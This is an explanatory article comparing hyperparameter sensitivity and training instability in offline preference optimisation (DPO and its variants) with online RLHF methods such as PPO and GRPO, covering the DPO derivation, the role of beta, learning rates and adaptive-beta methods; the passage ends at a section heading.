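# Hyperparameter sensitivity and training instability in offline preference optimisation, compared with online RLHF

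## Offline and online preference training, and the settings each needs

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model. A model trained only to continue text from a large corpus writes fluently but makes a poor assistant, and developers usually correct this in two steps. They first train it on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which produces the SFT model. They then train the SFT model on comparisons, called preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label recording which answer a judge, either a person or another language model, preferred. The preferred answer is the chosen response, and the other is the rejected response.

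Offline preference optimisation trains on a fixed dataset of preference pairs and samples no new answers during the run. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced its best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO). In online RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the current model writes answers during training and learns from their scores, which usually come from a reward model. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the classic algorithm for this, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that needs fewer training resources.

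Strictly, "offline" describes where the training answers come from, so the same loss can be used offline or online. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the number of updates between refreshes of the model that writes the answers. They ran the same DPO loss with a refresh after every update (online), with no refreshes (offline), and at intervals in between. Without a qualifier, "DPO" normally means the offline version.

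### From comparisons to a loss

Both families start from the same account of how judges choose. The Bradley–Terry model supposes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a judge preferring one answer to another depends on the gap between their rewards:

p(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

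Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, and DPO relies on this.

Online RLHF first trains a reward model to estimate these rewards. The reward model is typically a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Developers train it to minimise −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for its InstructGPT models. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and OpenAI trained the reward model on every preference pair from these rankings.

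A reward model is only accurate on answers like those it learned from, so chasing its score without restraint is risky. The remedy is to charge the model for drifting away from a frozen copy of its starting point, the reference model, which is usually the SFT model. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the drift. It is the average, over answers drawn from the trained model π, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), where π_ref is the reference model. It equals zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. The KL-regularised objective is then to maximise

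average reward − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where λ is the KL coefficient. As Rafailov and colleagues explain, the penalty also preserves variety and discourages the model from settling on a single high-reward answer.

PPO approaches the maximum of this objective by trial and error. DPO exploits the fact that the maximum has an exact formula. Dividing the objective by −λ turns it into a minimisation of the average of

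log π(y|x) − log [π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ)]

The second term looks like the log of a probability, except that the quantities in the square brackets do not sum to 1 over all answers. Dividing them by their sum, Z(x), fixes this, and the expression becomes a KL divergence between π and the rescaled distribution, less log Z(x), which π cannot affect. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions match, so the best model is

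π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

The best model multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. If the reference model assigns two answers the same probability and their rewards differ by one unit, the higher-reward answer ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other at λ = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at λ = 0.1.

Nobody can compute Z(x), because it sums over every possible answer. But taking logs and solving for the reward gives

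r(x, y) = λ · log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + λ · log Z(x)

and the last term is the same for both answers in a pair. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference, so the term cancels. What remains expresses the judge's preference entirely through probabilities that the two language models supply, and no separate reward model is necessary. Putting the model in training in place of π* and maximising the likelihood of the recorded preferences yields the DPO loss for one pair:

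loss = −log σ(βΔ)

The margin Δ is the log-ratio of the chosen response minus the log-ratio of the rejected response. A response's log-ratio is its log-probability under the trained model minus its log-probability under the reference model. The coefficient β serves the same purpose as λ. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) distinguishes the two, with β equal to λ divided by the amount of noise in the judges' choices. That noise is usually set to 1, which makes β equal to λ.

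Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −42, and after some training the policy gives them −38 and −45. The log-ratios are +2 and −3, so their difference Δ is 5. With β = 0.1, the loss is −log σ(0.5), or about 0.47. At the start of any run, the policy and the reference model are identical, so Δ is 0 and the loss is about 0.69.

### One training step of each method

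| | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in memory | Trained model, reference model | Trained model, reference model, reward model, value model | Trained model, reward model or answer checker, and a reference model if there is a KL penalty |
| What the step draws | Stored preference pairs | Prompts, with new answers from the current model | Prompts, with a group of new answers to each from the current model |
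| What it computes | Log-probabilities of both responses under both models, then Δ and the loss | Rewards, KL penalties, value estimates, advantages, probability ratios | Rewards, advantages relative to the group, probability ratios, any KL penalty |
| What it updates | Trained model | Trained model and value model | Trained model |

The DPO step closely resembles ordinary supervised training. Its gradient raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's, with a weight of βσ(−βΔ), which is close to β when the model ranks the pair badly wrong and shrinks towards zero as the ranking improves. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weight could make the model degenerate, and one of their samples consists almost entirely of the word "when". In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert recommends computing the reference model's log-probabilities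 once and storing them, since that model never changes. This cuts peak memory by about half. DPO works best when the reference model resembles the model that generated the pairs. Where no such model was available, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned a substitute on the chosen responses.

In a PPO step, the current model answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores each finished answer, and the software subtracts a KL penalty at every token. A value model, often about as large as the trained model, predicts how much reward is still to come at each point in an answer. A token's advantage is roughly how much better the outcome was than that prediction. PPO then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. In the InstructGPT runs, each round covered 512 answers in eight minibatches of 64, so by the second minibatch the model already differed from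 the version that wrote the answers. PPO measures this difference by the ratio between the two versions' probabilities for each token, and its objective stops rewarding further movement once the ratio leaves a set range around 1.

GRPO drops the value model. Its designers point out that the reward usually arrives only at an answer's last token, which makes it hard to train a value model that is accurate at every token. GRPO instead samples many answers to the same question and calculates each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers to a maths problem is correct and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO also moves the KL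 penalty out of the reward and into the loss.

### The settings

The table below gives one published or typical value for each setting. The DPO column lists the defaults of Rafailov and colleagues. The PPO column follows InstructGPT, except for the learning rate, which is the typical range from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The GRPO column follows *DeepSeekMath*, except for the clipping range, which is the default in Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation*, a manual for a training library.

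| Setting | What it does | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Sets the size of each update | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1–5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| β or KL coefficient | Sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference model | 0.1 (0.5 for summarisation) | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Clipping range ε | Sets how far a probability ratio may move from 1 before further movement earns nothing | None | 0.2 | 0.2 |
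| Batch size | Sets how much data goes into a round of training | 64 pairs | 512 answers, in minibatches of 64 | 1,024 |
| Passes over the data | Sets how often training reuses the same answers | One or more over the whole dataset | One over each fresh batch | One update per fresh batch |
| Sampling | Sets how many new answers the model writes and how varied they are | None during the run | Temperature 1 | 64 answers per question |

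Temperature scales the randomness of sampling, and at 1 the model's own probabilities apply unchanged.

The numbers in the second row cannot be compared across columns, because a KL coefficient trades drift against reward and its effect depends on the units of the reward. Halving every reward has the same effect on the balance as doubling the coefficient. Some recent GRPO runs omit the KL penalty. *AgentMath* (2025) does so to encourage exploration, and Unsloth sets the coefficient to 0 by default, which also avoids loading a reference model. The clipping range ε also has no effect when each fresh batch is used for a single update, as in *DeepSeekMath*, because the model being updated is the one that generated the answers, so every probability ratio is 1.

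Published recipes also differ. InstructGPT's developers made one pass over each batch of answers, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists four as typical and warns that too many will overfit the batch. The same guide says that the model exploits flaws in the reward model if the KL coefficient is too low, and stays stuck at the SFT model if it is too high.

PPO requires more tuning than the table shows. InstructGPT's developers also had to choose a learning rate for the value model and a weight for the ordinary text-prediction gradients they mixed in to protect other skills. They trained the reward model separately, with its own settings. DPO has far fewer settings, which is a large part of its appeal, but they can still be hard to get right.

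### Sensitivity and instability

Hyperparameter sensitivity and training instability are different problems that need different remedies. Hyperparameter sensitivity is how much the final result changes when a setting chosen before training changes. Training instability is divergence, collapse or large unexplained variation, either within a run or between repeated runs with the same settings. As an invented example, suppose two methods are each trained four times at each of three learning rates, and each resulting model's score is the percentage of comparisons it wins against a fixed opponent.

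| | Low rate | Middle rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 41, 41, 42, 41 | 55, 56, 55, 55 | 48, 47, 48, 48 |
| Method B | 54, 55, 54, 55 | 55, 54, 9, 55 | 54, 55, 55, 54 |

Method A never collapses, and its repeated runs agree to within a point, but a poor learning rate can lower its score by up to 14 points, even if every loss curve is smooth. Method B hardly responds to the learning rate, but one of its twelve runs collapsed. Method A therefore needs a search over settings, while Method B needs monitoring, saved checkpoints and the budget to start again. A developer who can run each setting only once cannot tell the two problems apart. Averages are little help, because a single bad run pulls Method B's average at the middle learning rate down to 43, which makes the setting itself look bad.

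Real results also mix sensitivity with instability. Schulman and colleagues tested versions of PPO on seven simulated robots, with three random seeds each, and scored them on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. Clipping ranges of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 averaged 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70, which shows mild sensitivity. Removing the clipping gave an average of −0.39, which was negative only because training on one robot ended far below random behaviour.

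InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model was very sensitive to the number of passes over the training data, and a second pass quickly led to overfitting, but changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference. Training was unstable at 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI used the smaller reward model throughout.

### The early expectation

Rafailov and colleagues called RLHF "a complex and often unstable procedure" and introduced DPO as a stable alternative that needed no significant hyperparameter tuning. Their theoretical reason was that DPO avoids having to estimate a baseline, the reward to expect from a prompt before seeing any answer. In the KL-regularised objective, the term log Z(x) plays this role. Leaving it out does not change the best model, but it can make PPO's gradient estimates very noisy, and a value model that learns it is also hard to train. DPO needs no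 estimate because the term cancels. Hu and colleagues argued for offline alignment on similar practical grounds the same year.

The experiments behind the claim were encouraging but narrow. On summaries of Reddit posts, DPO won about 61% of comparisons against human-written references without meaningful tuning of β, while PPO won 57% at its best. That is good evidence that a usable setting was easy to find for models of up to 6 billion parameters, but little evidence of what happens at other settings. Only one experiment swept β, from 0.05 to 5 on a film-review task, to trace how much reward DPO obtained for a given drift from the reference model. Each DPO run used a different β, so the sweep could not measure instability between runs at the same setting.

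DPO is still widely described as stable. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says it improves training stability, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls it more stable than PPO. Lambert agrees that offline methods are simpler and more stable, but recalls that after the DPO paper came out in May 2023, people needed until about the autumn to find data and settings that worked. This delay suggests that DPO is sensitive to such choices, and later work supports that reading. Kruzhilov treats DPO's dependence on β as an established empirical fact. Mahadik (2026) trained models of several sizes over a dense grid of settings for *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, and reports that performance depends strongly on both β and the learning rate, and that good settings for one dataset do not carry over to another.

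## Setting the regularisation strength β

At the optimum of the KL-regularised objective, a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference model. This is the usual account of β, but real training runs stop before reaching that optimum. During training, β also changes the size of the updates, and this second effect can cancel or even reverse the first.

### Two roles in one gradient

The DPO loss for one pair, −log σ(βΔ), equals log(1 + e^(−βΔ)). Differentiating with respect to the margin gives

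∂loss/∂Δ = −β · e^(−βΔ) / (1 + e^(−βΔ)) = −βσ(−βΔ)

Apart from its sign, this is the weight of each pair in a DPO step. β appears in it twice and has a different effect each time.

Inside the sigmoid, β determines how large the margin Δ must be for the model to assign a given probability to the recorded preference. That probability, σ(βΔ), reaches 90% when βΔ is about 2.2, which takes a margin of 22 at β = 0.1 and 220 at β = 0.01. Past that point, σ(−βΔ) is below 0.1 and the pair has little further influence on training. A smaller β therefore lets pairs influence training for longer, as the usual account describes.

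The β in front of the sigmoid multiplies the whole gradient. At the start of a run, when Δ is 0, the gradient is −β/2, which is −0.05 at β = 0.1 and −0.005 at β = 0.01. Under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each parameter by the learning rate times its gradient, dividing β by ten initially slows training as much as dividing the learning rate by ten.

A lower β raises the margin at which a preference pair stops having much effect on training, but slows the approach to that margin. The outcome therefore depends on when training stops. The loss doesn't determine when to stop, because preference datasets usually record one label per pair, and for a single label the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The slowdown comes from a factor of β in front of the gradient, which Kruzhilov also finds in most variants of DPO. The main exception is IPO, which uses a squared-error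 loss. Its initial gradient is proportional to 1/β, so a smaller β makes its updates larger.

### Dead zone, peak and decline

To work out where a run ends up, Kruzhilov introduces a tolerance τ and assumes that updates on a pair become negligible once the gradient's size falls below it. The tolerance lumps together the noise from random batches, the decay of the learning rate and the limited number of steps. Setting βσ(−βΔ) equal to τ and solving for the margin gives

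Δ* = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1), for β > 2τ

If β is 2τ or less, the initial gradient, β/2, is no larger than the tolerance τ, and training hardly progresses. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Above it, the final margin rises steeply with β, peaks when β is about 4.6τ, and then declines roughly as log(β/τ)/β, which is the only part of this pattern that the usual account fits.

Kruzhilov checked this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, using about 36,000 preference pairs from the HelpSteer3 dataset. The runs trained only small added matrices (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA), using SGD with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and a batch size of 24 for six passes over the data. Averaged over five seeds, the first logged gradients were proportional to β to within about 2% over a twentyfold range of β, as the formula implies.

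The final KL divergence from the reference model was 0.04 per token at β = 0.0005 and 0.35 at β = 0.001, the two smallest values, then 0.83 at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.014 at β = 0.002 and 0.008 at β = 0.01, so chance cannot explain the difference between those two settings, which reflects sensitivity to β rather than training instability.

The table below sets the formula, with τ = 0.0006, beside results from a denser version of the same sweep.

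| β | Margin from the formula | Measured mean margin | Measured KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 (dead zone) | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.003 | 462 | 152 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.075 | 64 | 22 | 0.07 |

The formula predicts the shape of the curve correctly, but outside the dead zone its margins are about three to four times too large. This is because it gives a ceiling for one idealised pair, while the measurements average over some 1,900 held-out pairs. The first row also shows that the dead zone is not completely dead. The agreement in shape is weaker evidence than it looks, since Kruzhilov estimated τ from this same sweep. Estimating τ from the position of the peak gives 0.0006, and fitting the whole curve gives 0.00064. Neither value can be assumed to hold for another run, because τ depends on the learning rate, the schedule, the model and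 the data.

### How much of this survives under AdamW

Preference training normally uses AdamW rather than SGD. AdamW divides each parameter's average recent gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, plus a tiny constant (10⁻⁸ by default) that prevents division by zero. Multiplying every gradient by β scales both the average and the estimate by β, so the factor cancels unless the gradients are so small that the constant dominates the denominator.

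Kruzhilov used logged gradients to estimate the β at which the constant would halve a step. At the start of training, this threshold was about 10⁻⁵ for a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model and below 10⁻⁶ for Qwen3-4B, and both thresholds fell as the gradients grew. The usual β of 0.01 to 0.1 is at least roughly a thousand times the higher threshold, so AdamW hides the effect almost completely in that range. With AdamW on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by GPT-4, Qwen3-4B stayed near the reference model when β was 10⁻⁶ or lower and learned clearly when it was 0.001.

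The dead zone therefore matters little in an ordinary AdamW run, where a smaller β does tend to allow more drift. It becomes relevant if you switch to SGD, use an extremely small β or raise AdamW's numerical stability constant.

The choice of β still matters a lot in the usual range, because β remains inside the sigmoid. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, trained Mistral-7B with DPO at several values of β and scored the models on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions that GPT-4 grades out of ten. Only β = 0.01 did relatively well, and the other values scored much lower, some below the SFT model, even though the training curves and the validation results on preference data looked similar.

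### Why the loss cannot choose β

Very different models can have similar loss curves because the DPO loss depends on β and the margin Δ only through their product. A margin of 100 at β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 at β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313, although the first model has moved twice as far in log-ratio terms. At a very small β, the loss can also stay close to its starting value of 0.69 while the model changes substantially. Using AdamW does not help, because these effects do not depend on the optimiser.

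Kruzhilov demonstrated the problem with two SGD settings on UltraFeedback, each run with four seeds for six passes. One used β = 0.01 with a learning rate of 10⁻³, and the other doubled β and halved the learning rate.

| | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Final validation DPO loss | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| Final KL per token | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, corrected for length | 48.6% | 62.4% |

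AlpacaEval 2 is a benchmark in which a judge model compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The two models' validation losses agree to within 0.001, but one model drifted about three times as far as the other and its win rate was 14 percentage points lower. Validation loss would therefore have been no help in choosing between these settings.

This pair of settings also shows that the learning rate can compensate for β's effect on the speed of training but not for its effect on the stopping point. Under SGD, a step changes the margin in proportion to the learning rate times βσ(−βΔ). Early on, σ(−βΔ) is close to one half at any β, so only the product of β and the learning rate matters, and the two runs widen their margins at about the same speed. Later, the sigmoid saturates first in the run with the larger β. The other run continues until its βΔ is about the same, which takes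 twice the margin.

The match is only approximate in practice. On HelpSteer3, a similar pair of runs had nearly equal validation losses but a tenfold difference in KL. On HH-RLHF, a noisier set of human preferences, the validation losses differed by up to 0.03 and the KL by a factor of two to three. With AdamW, the learning rate alone controls the early speed, but a higher learning rate and a smaller β can both move the model further from the reference in a fixed number of steps. A sweep over β at one learning rate can therefore favour a value only because it suits that rate, which is the reason to search over both jointly, as Mahadik did.

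Comparing runs at different β requires a metric whose formula does not include β. Kruzhilov uses two: the KL divergence, estimated from answers sampled on validation prompts, and a validation loss in which the coefficient on the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses is 1 for every run. Neither measures answer quality, so final selection still requires evaluating the answers. In the UltraFeedback comparison, the model with the lower KL was better, but in the HelpSteer3 sweep, β = 0.3 gave the lowest KL because that model had barely learned anything.

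### Reports of abrupt changes

Pollanen (2026) argues in *The Viscosity of Logic* that curves are not always as smooth as those so far, for which a coarse sweep would find roughly the right region. Pollanen trained three 7-billion-parameter base models (Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen-1.5) at 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1. Every run started from a fresh copy of the model and used AdamW, LoRA, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 200 steps with a batch size of 4. Most settings had one seed.

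Fourteen short test items then measured logic, arithmetic, formatting, handling of negation and resistance to false claims. The score on each item is the length-normalised log-probability of the correct answer minus that of an incorrect one, so a positive score means the correct answer has the higher value.

In Mistral, the average over the three logic items was positive at only three of the 13 β values: +0.16 at β = 0.008, +0.04 at 0.010 and +0.15 at 0.012. It was slightly negative at 0.009, and reached −0.65 at 0.001 and −0.44 at 0.05. The step-to-step fluctuation of the DPO margin also dropped by 37% between β = 0.008 and 0.009. Pollanen describes this as a phase transition. Qwen's scores changed gradually over the same sweep, and LLaMA-2's logic score stayed negative throughout, including in a check with learning rates that differed by a factor of 20.

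The evidence for a sharp boundary is weak. Across five seeds at β = 0.006, Mistral's logic score had a standard deviation of about 0.13, roughly as large as the positive scores, so a change of sign between neighbouring values in a single-seed sweep could easily be noise. The average also hides large differences between the three logic items. At β = 0.01, one scored +2.38 and the other two were clearly negative. The results do support Pollanen's advice to run at least three seeds near any apparent best value.

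The same experiments also give a reason not to choose β by the training objective. In LLaMA-2, the final DPO margin and the logic score had a correlation of −0.91 across the 13 values of β, so choosing the largest margin would have favoured the runs that did worst on logic. In Mistral the correlation was +0.27, so larger margins do not consistently go with worse logic scores, but the margin is still an unreliable guide. Pollanen adds that accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, peaked at β = 0.02 while logic was "strongly negative", but the logic score at that β in the published sweep is −0.02, which is practically zero.

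Pollanen also tested for hysteresis, that is, whether earlier training at a different β affects the final model. One group of Mistral models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01. A second group trained for 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then for 200 more at β = 0.01. With five seeds each, the mean logic score was +0.29 in the first group and −0.12 in the second, which also had worse formatting. A paired t-test on the logic scores gives p = 0.032. A rank test gives p = 0.0625, the lowest value possible with five pairs.

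Pollanen concludes that training at a higher β does damage that lowering β later cannot undo. But the second group also trained for twice as long, and no comparison group trained for 400 steps at β = 0.01, so overtraining on the same data would explain the result equally well. Until someone runs that comparison, the result is only a reason to be careful with schedules that lower β during training.

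### A parallel in image models

β causes similar trouble outside language models. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SIPO*, studied Diffusion-DPO, which applies the DPO idea to diffusion models. These models create an image by removing noise over many timesteps. When the researchers varied β, larger values made the updates conservative and smaller ones degraded performance through overly aggressive updates. The training loss could also start to rise again late in a run, while test accuracy fell.

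Yang and colleagues traced much of the instability to particular timesteps. For each timestep they computed an importance weight, a ratio comparing the probability of a denoising step under the model with its probability under the true noising process. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the weights fell below 0.9 only in roughly the first 63 of 1,000 timesteps. Leaving out those timesteps widened the gap between the rewards of preferred and rejected images, but both rewards still fell. Also weighting the updates by importance raised the reward of preferred images and lowered that of rejected images.

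SIPO builds on this by clipping the weights to a range around 1 and using them to rescale each update. In the paper's comparison, SIPO's results varied less with β than Diffusion-DPO's, though the clipping range is an additional hyperparameter. The diagnosis does not apply directly to language models, which have no denoising timesteps, but it suggests that a few unreliable terms in the loss can cause sensitivity to β.

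### Taking β out of the step size

The most direct remedy for β's double role is to divide the loss by β. Kruzhilov proposes the centred-softplus loss:

loss = (1/β) · log[(1 + e^(−βΔ)) / 2]

The gradient of the rescaled loss with respect to the margin Δ is −σ(−βΔ), which is −1/2 at the start of a run for any β. The rescaling only divides the loss by a positive constant and subtracts another, so it does not change which model minimises the loss. Under the same kind of stopping rule, the final margin now falls steadily as β rises, with no dead zone or peak, so the usual account of β also holds for SGD.

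The change adds no settings, but to reproduce the same SGD updates, a developer must multiply the old learning rate by β, so 2 × 10⁻⁴ at β = 0.01 becomes 2 × 10⁻⁶. Kruzhilov compared the two losses on HelpSteer3 with learning rates matched in this way and eight seeds each. The length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 54.7% for standard DPO and 55.5% for the new loss, and no benchmark showed a statistically significant difference. This is expected, because the matched learning rates make the two procedures almost equivalent.

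The centred-softplus loss makes training easier to monitor and tune. In a single-seed version of the UltraFeedback comparison, where the standard loss curves overlapped, the centred-softplus training losses ended at −17.5 for β = 0.01 and −9.0 for β = 0.02. AdamW already cancels constant factors in the gradient, so its users benefit mostly from the more readable curves. They would also have to reset any gradient-clipping threshold, since the new gradients are larger by a factor of 1/β. The loss also allows β = 0, where it becomes −Δ/2 and never saturates, but Kruzhilov found those runs less stable than any with a positive β.

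### Letting the setting vary during training

Other methods keep a DPO-like loss but adjust one of its settings during training. β-DPO (Wu and colleagues, 2024) and ε-DPO, introduced in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025), adjust β. Liao and colleagues' RMiPO instead uses mutual information to adjust a target margin. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates from their comparison.

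| Method | What it adjusts | Settings it adds to DPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Nothing | None | 40.3% | 26.8% |
| β-DPO | β for each batch | Strength of adjustment, share of pairs to filter | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| ε-DPO | β for each pair | Size of the test change in β | 46.4% | 35.6% |
| RMiPO | Target margin for each pair | Lower and upper limits of the target margin | 49.1% | 38.1% |

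These scores come from tuned versions of each method, so they measure its best performance rather than its sensitivity to hyperparameters. A method could outscore DPO when both are tuned and still be just as hard to tune.

β-DPO starts from the idea that β should depend on the quality of the data. As Liao and colleagues summarise it, the rule is

β_i = [1 + α(M_i − M₀)] · β₀

where M_i is the current margin multiplied by the base value β₀, M₀ is a reference level for that quantity, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. Pairs with unusually large margins call for a larger β, and a filter removes outliers. With β₀ = 0.1, α = 0.6 and an M_i that exceeds the reference level by 0.5, β rises to 0.13.

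Lee and colleagues object that β-DPO in practice sets one β for a whole batch, so its behaviour depends on how the software divides the data into smaller batches. In the table, β-DPO beats DPO on Llama-3 but loses to it on Mistral. Developers must still choose β₀, and the published search ranges cover four values of α and six filter levels.

ε-DPO sets β separately for each pair. At each step it asks whether a slightly different β would separate the two responses better. Training a new model to find out would be far too expensive, so Lee and colleagues use an approximation. Each model's raw scores for the next token are called logits. Moving the trained model's logits a little further from the reference model's imitates training with a smaller β, and moving them a little closer imitates a larger β. The size of the move is ε, which has nothing to do with the clipping range in PPO.

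The method then compares the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses in the three versions. If the gap grows steadily as β falls, the pair gets the smaller value, β/(1 + ε). If it grows steadily as β rises, the pair gets the larger value, β/(1 − ε). Otherwise β stays the same. The average β over the batch becomes the starting value for the next step. DPO computes both sets of logits anyway, so the method needs no extra passes through either model.

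On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Lee and colleagues report that ε-DPO scored about six points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and four points higher on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions. The MT-Bench score did not change. For these results, they searched over three values of ε and four learning rates but fixed the initial β at 0.01, which earlier work had found best for DPO on the same task. A smaller experiment with Gemma-2-2B on human preference data varied the initial β from 0.01 to 0.5, and ε-DPO's best win rate was higher than DPO's.

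ε-DPO and β-DPO also tend to adjust β in opposite directions. β-DPO gives a larger β to pairs with large margins. Lee and colleagues found that the pairs for which their rule chooses a larger β have smaller margins on average, and they argue that these confusing pairs deserve more weight. They also give an example where a large margin is a poor sign of quality: the pair has one of the highest margins in the dataset, but its chosen response consists of little more than links to Wikipedia. Since both methods improved on DPO in at least some tests, it remains unclear why adapting β helps, or how much of the gain comes from the particular rule.

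RMiPO leaves β fixed and drops the reference model. It builds on SimPO, a loss that requires the chosen response to beat the rejected one by a target margin γ, and it sets γ separately for each pair. The signal is pointwise mutual information, log π(y|x) − log π(y), which measures how much more likely an answer becomes once the model has seen the prompt. A bland answer that would fit almost any prompt has a low value. If D is the chosen response's value minus the rejected response's value, then

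γ = γ_min + (γ_max − γ_min) · e^(−max(0, D))

With the published limits of 0.3 and 1.6, γ is 1.6 when D is zero or negative, 0.78 when D is 1 and 0.36 when D is 3. Pairs that the model already separates clearly get a low target and soon stop contributing to training, while ambiguous pairs keep a high target.

Liao and colleagues list a single set of values for RMiPO, with β = 2.0 and the limits above, and report strong results on four starting models from two families. This is more direct evidence that RMiPO is easy to tune than a high score on one model would be, though all four models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and the main tests use one preference dataset. Training took about 6.75 hours, compared with nearly 8 hours for DPO, β-DPO and ε-DPO.

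Their theoretical case for leaving β fixed is less convincing. They argue that γ determines where training settles and β only changes the steepness of the sigmoid, but that steepness determines how much weight each pair receives, so β can also change where training settles. They acknowledge that RMiPO works only if β is within a reasonable range, and that extreme values destabilise it and every other method they considered.

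## Setting the learning rate and the length of training

DPO usually needs a much lower learning rate than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *WildTrace* (2026), a study of training-data detection, retrained the open model OLMo 3 7B at 8 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 10⁻⁶ for DPO, which is 80 times lower. Mahadik used 3 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and centred the DPO search on rates from 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁶. The gap was much smaller in *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which ran SFT at only 2 × 10⁻⁶ and found that the best DPO rates were two to four times lower.

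### Why preference losses need small steps

A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so small changes add up. Suppose an update raises the log-probability of each token in the preferred response by 0.02 nats (the unit of natural logarithms), which turns a probability of 50% into 51%. Over 500 tokens, the response's log-ratio rises by 10. At β = 0.1 this adds 1.0 to βΔ, which raises the probability the model assigns to the recorded preference from 50% to 73%. If the rejected response also loses 0.02 nats per token over 500 tokens, that probability rises to 88% instead. SFT usually averages its loss over tokens, so the same update would lower the SFT loss by only 0.02.

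Summing also makes the gradient larger. AdamW cancels a constant factor, but not differences in gradient size between pairs in a batch, so long responses tend to influence an update more than short ones.

Some versions of DPO avoid this by dividing each log-ratio by the response's length. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes such a loss for OLMo 2, with β = 5. The shift of 0.02 nats per token then adds 0.1 at any length. For 500-token responses, this β corresponds to 0.01 in standard DPO. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) convert a standard β to a length-normalised one by multiplying it by the median response length, which turned 0.05 into 18.2 on their data. They warn that the conversion matches only the typical size of the reward differences, and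 that the two losses do not restrain drift equally.

For a consistently ranked pair, the loss also has no minimum at any finite margin. The gradient shrinks as the margin grows. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) treat this as a problem in *LSC-DPO* and adjust the loss during training to keep the signal near a target level. But AdamW partly offsets the shrinkage, because it divides each update by an estimate of the typical gradient size, which shrinks too. Most runs end because the learning rate decays or the data runs out.

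Finally, the log-probability of a rejected response can fall indefinitely, whereas that of a chosen response cannot exceed 0, so a chosen response that starts at −40 can gain at most 40. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This derivative is 0.01 for a token that the loss has pushed up to 99%, but 0.99 for one it has pushed down to 1%. SFT only pushes tokens up, so its gradient on each token shrinks as the token becomes more likely. In DPO, only the sigmoid weight restrains the downward push.

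### The SimPO advice and its influence

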